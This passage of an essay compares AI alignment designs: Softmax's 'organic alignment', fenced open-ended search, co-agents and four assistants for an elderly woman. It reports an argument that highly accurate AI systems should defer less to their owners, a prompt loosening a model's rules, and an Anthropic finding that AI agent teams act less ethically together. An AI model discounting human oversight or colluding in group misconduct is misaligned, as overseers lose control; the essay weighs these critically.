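Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, thinks developers shouldn't steer AI systems at all. According to Core Memory's *exclusive emmett shear is back with softmax*, he started the company Softmax with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. They want to develop "organic alignment", in which peers find their roles in a larger whole while keeping their individual identities.

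The main example is again the body. Softmax's *Align to flourish* points out that liver cells and muscle cells do very different things from day to day but share the goal of keeping the organism healthy. Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical alignment", in which a system follows a person's intentions or a set of rules. That works until the person or the rules are wrong, which is more likely when the system is smarter. Softmax calls hierarchy a trap because it works best on weak systems, which need it least.

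Suppose an owner and her machine answer the same yes-or-no questions, their mistakes are independent, and she is right 95% of the time. If the machine is right 60% of the time, she is right in about 93% of their disagreements, so it should nearly always defer to her. If it is right 99% of the time, she is right in only about 16% of them, so deferring would usually give the wrong answer.

A machine's accuracy is a reason to trust it on questions of fact, but not on what to aim for. It may know more about medicine than its user does and still recommend the drug that earns its manufacturer the most money. Softmax says that a smarter agent is more capable of aligning itself. That is probably true, but the agent must also have the goal of doing so.

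Softmax wants agents to learn the shared goal by living together. It simulates simple, game-like worlds in which agents learn from one another through reinforcement learning. It plans for small groups that align well to become larger agents, which would then train together, and so on until the agents could join groups that include people. This approach addresses motive, since an agent that depends on a group has some reason to want the group to flourish.

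*Align to flourish* describes the simulations but reports no results from them. Softmax later made the Alignment League Benchmark to measure how good a teammate an agent is, as well as how smart it is. In its first game, Cogs vs Clips, AI agents have to survive and produce things together on an asteroid. Their goals are fixed for now, but Softmax wants later versions to require agents to develop shared goals of their own, and to include human players.

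A high score would be good evidence of teamwork, but it wouldn't show that the agents cared about anyone outside the team, so the versions with human players matter most. Softmax is still working on the problem. Its *Essays and research* includes an essay from April 2026 on teaching AI to "supercooperate" and another from October on where trust in AI systems comes from.

Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail. He has compared its failures to cancer and those of hierarchy to coups, and says that every agent has to keep aligning itself all the time. That is hard in a large group, because if each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of going wrong on a given day, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The body, which inspired organic alignment, relies partly on enforcement, since its immune system finds and kills rogue cells whether or not they have come to share the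 body's goals.

### Open-ended search with a fence

A designer who cared most about spontaneity would build a system that generates new things without aiming at a target. Novelty search does this, and coding agents that keep an archive of their earlier versions do it in part. The worry is that a search without a target also has no way to tell which results to avoid.

The usual precaution is to let the system explore in isolation and test what it produces before anyone uses it. If it generates 10,000 designs, 100 of them dangerous, and the test catches 95% of the dangerous ones, five still get through. If the system then creates new designs by copying unusual ones that passed, it may copy those five. The test is also likely to be weakest on designs unlike any its developers had seen, which are the ones a search for novelty favours.

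It should help to change the tests regularly, keep some of them out of the search, and have people decide what leaves the isolated environment. None of this requires the search to have a target. But a rule about what may leave is a goal fixed beforehand, so a safe version of the design combines a spontaneous search with a predefined limit on its output. Doctor and colleagues would probably accept this, since they asked only for an element of spontaneity.

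A more radical version would have the system hold all its goals loosely, including that limit. The contemplative emptiness prompt came close to this by telling the model to treat its rules as context-dependent guidelines and to keep reconsidering whether they were appropriate. This might stop a model from refusing to discuss poisons with a worried parent, but it would also help someone with a clever argument that the rule against making poisons didn't apply to him. In the experiment, that prompt had the smallest effect on the safety score, so there is no evidence that it made the model worse and little evidence that it made it better.

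### Co-agents

Abram Demski suggests building "co-agents", tools that help a person thrive, instead of agents that act alone. A hearing aid is a simple example. It may process sound cleverly, but it's useless unless somebody is trying to listen. A machine that went to a party in someone's place and reported what people said would be an ordinary agent.

Relatedly, Doctor and colleagues say that artificial systems often depend on people to maintain them, so we may want to consider the machine and its maintainer together. Judged this way, a translation program that lets two people talk freely could be better than a more accurate one that takes over the conversation.

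The company Humans& raised $480 million for a similar idea, software that helps people work together, according to Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His*, which relies on *New York Times* reporting. One of its founders, Andi Peng, used to work at Anthropic, which she said liked to highlight how long its models could work alone. She sees machines and people as "complementary". The investment shows that some people expect such tools to sell, though Futurism is sceptical of the company's humane message.

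The main objection is that competition will favour agents that work alone. Suppose a worker costs $200 a day and either kind of software costs $20. With a co-agent she finishes 16 jobs a day, at $13.75 each. An autonomous agent finishes 8 jobs without her, at $2.50 each. If the agent gets 10% of jobs wrong and she gets 1% wrong, the co-agent is cheaper only when a mistake costs more than $125. If the agent's error rate falls to 2%, that threshold rises to $1,125.

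On these figures, co-agents could survive in surgery or law but not in routine office work, and their share would shrink as agents became more reliable. But the calculation includes the worker only as a cost. Somebody learning the piano doesn't want an agent that plays it for her. Co-agents should also do better where nobody can say in advance what a good result would be, because the person has to be involved to find out. Governments can also change the prices, for instance by making a company pay for all the harm its agents do.

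Joining agents together can also make them behave worse. Anthropic studied "AI organizations", teams of AI agents working towards a common goal, and found that their solutions were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's. The company warns that individually aligned agents can still misbehave as a group, much as each employee in an office may handle one harmless-looking part of a fraud. So a designer who relies on integration has to check the whole group, not just each agent in it. This also counts against assuming that Softmax's agents will become kinder as they form larger wholes.

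### One assistant, four specifications

Ruth is 84, lives alone and has a bad hip. She takes a tablet for her blood pressure, sings a little, and walks to the market every Thursday. Her daughter wants to buy her an assistant, and four designers each offer one.

| | Control | Care | Spontaneity | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Keep her uninjured and her blood pressure normal | Notice her distress and relieve it | Try new things and keep the ones that lead somewhere | Help her and the people around her do things themselves |
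| She refuses her tablet | Looks for a way to get her to take it | Asks what's bothering her | Suggests a different daily routine | Gets the pharmacist on the phone for her |
| The pavement is icy on Thursday | Orders the shopping and discourages her from going out | Weighs her fear of falling against her disappointment | Proposes a market stall in the hall | Asks a neighbour to walk with her |
| A quiet afternoon | Does nothing, because the readings are normal | Notices that she is lonely | Plays her some opera | Helps her arrange a visit from a friend |
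| Most likely failure | She is safe, and miserable indoors | It soothes her when she needs a doctor | It keeps experimenting when she wants some peace | The neighbour forgets, and nobody else feels responsible |

The control designer could fairly complain that his instruction is too crude. He can add to it that Ruth should be happy, see her friends and go out when she likes. He can also have the assistant raise her empowerment, in which case it will put salt on the path and leave the decision to her. Each addition makes his assistant more like the others, but he has to think of it beforehand or give the assistant some way to learn it.

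The other designers need his help too. If Ruth feels dizzy, every assistant has to know whether the tablet or a skipped breakfast caused it. A caring assistant that gets the cause wrong might bring her another tablet. All four assistants also need feedback to notice when their help hasn't worked.

The assistants hardly differ in an emergency. If Ruth falls at three in the morning and can't get up, they should all call an ambulance. The spontaneous assistant needs a fixed rule for this, because it shouldn't try something new in an emergency. The integrated one can ring Ruth's daughter too, but it shouldn't wait for her to answer before calling the ambulance.

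The assistants differ most if Ruth changes her mind about what she wants. If she decides to stop taking the tablets because they make her too tired to sing, the first assistant will keep trying to persuade her to take them until somebody rewrites its objective, which is still to keep her blood pressure normal. What the caring assistant does depends on whether its designer defined her optimal state as the healthiest one or the one she wants. The spontaneous assistant can take up singing as something new to explore, but it has no particular reason to attend to her blood pressure. The integrated assistant would arrange for her to talk it over with her doctor and her daughter. They may not agree with each other, and the assistant would then have to work out which of the three it serves.
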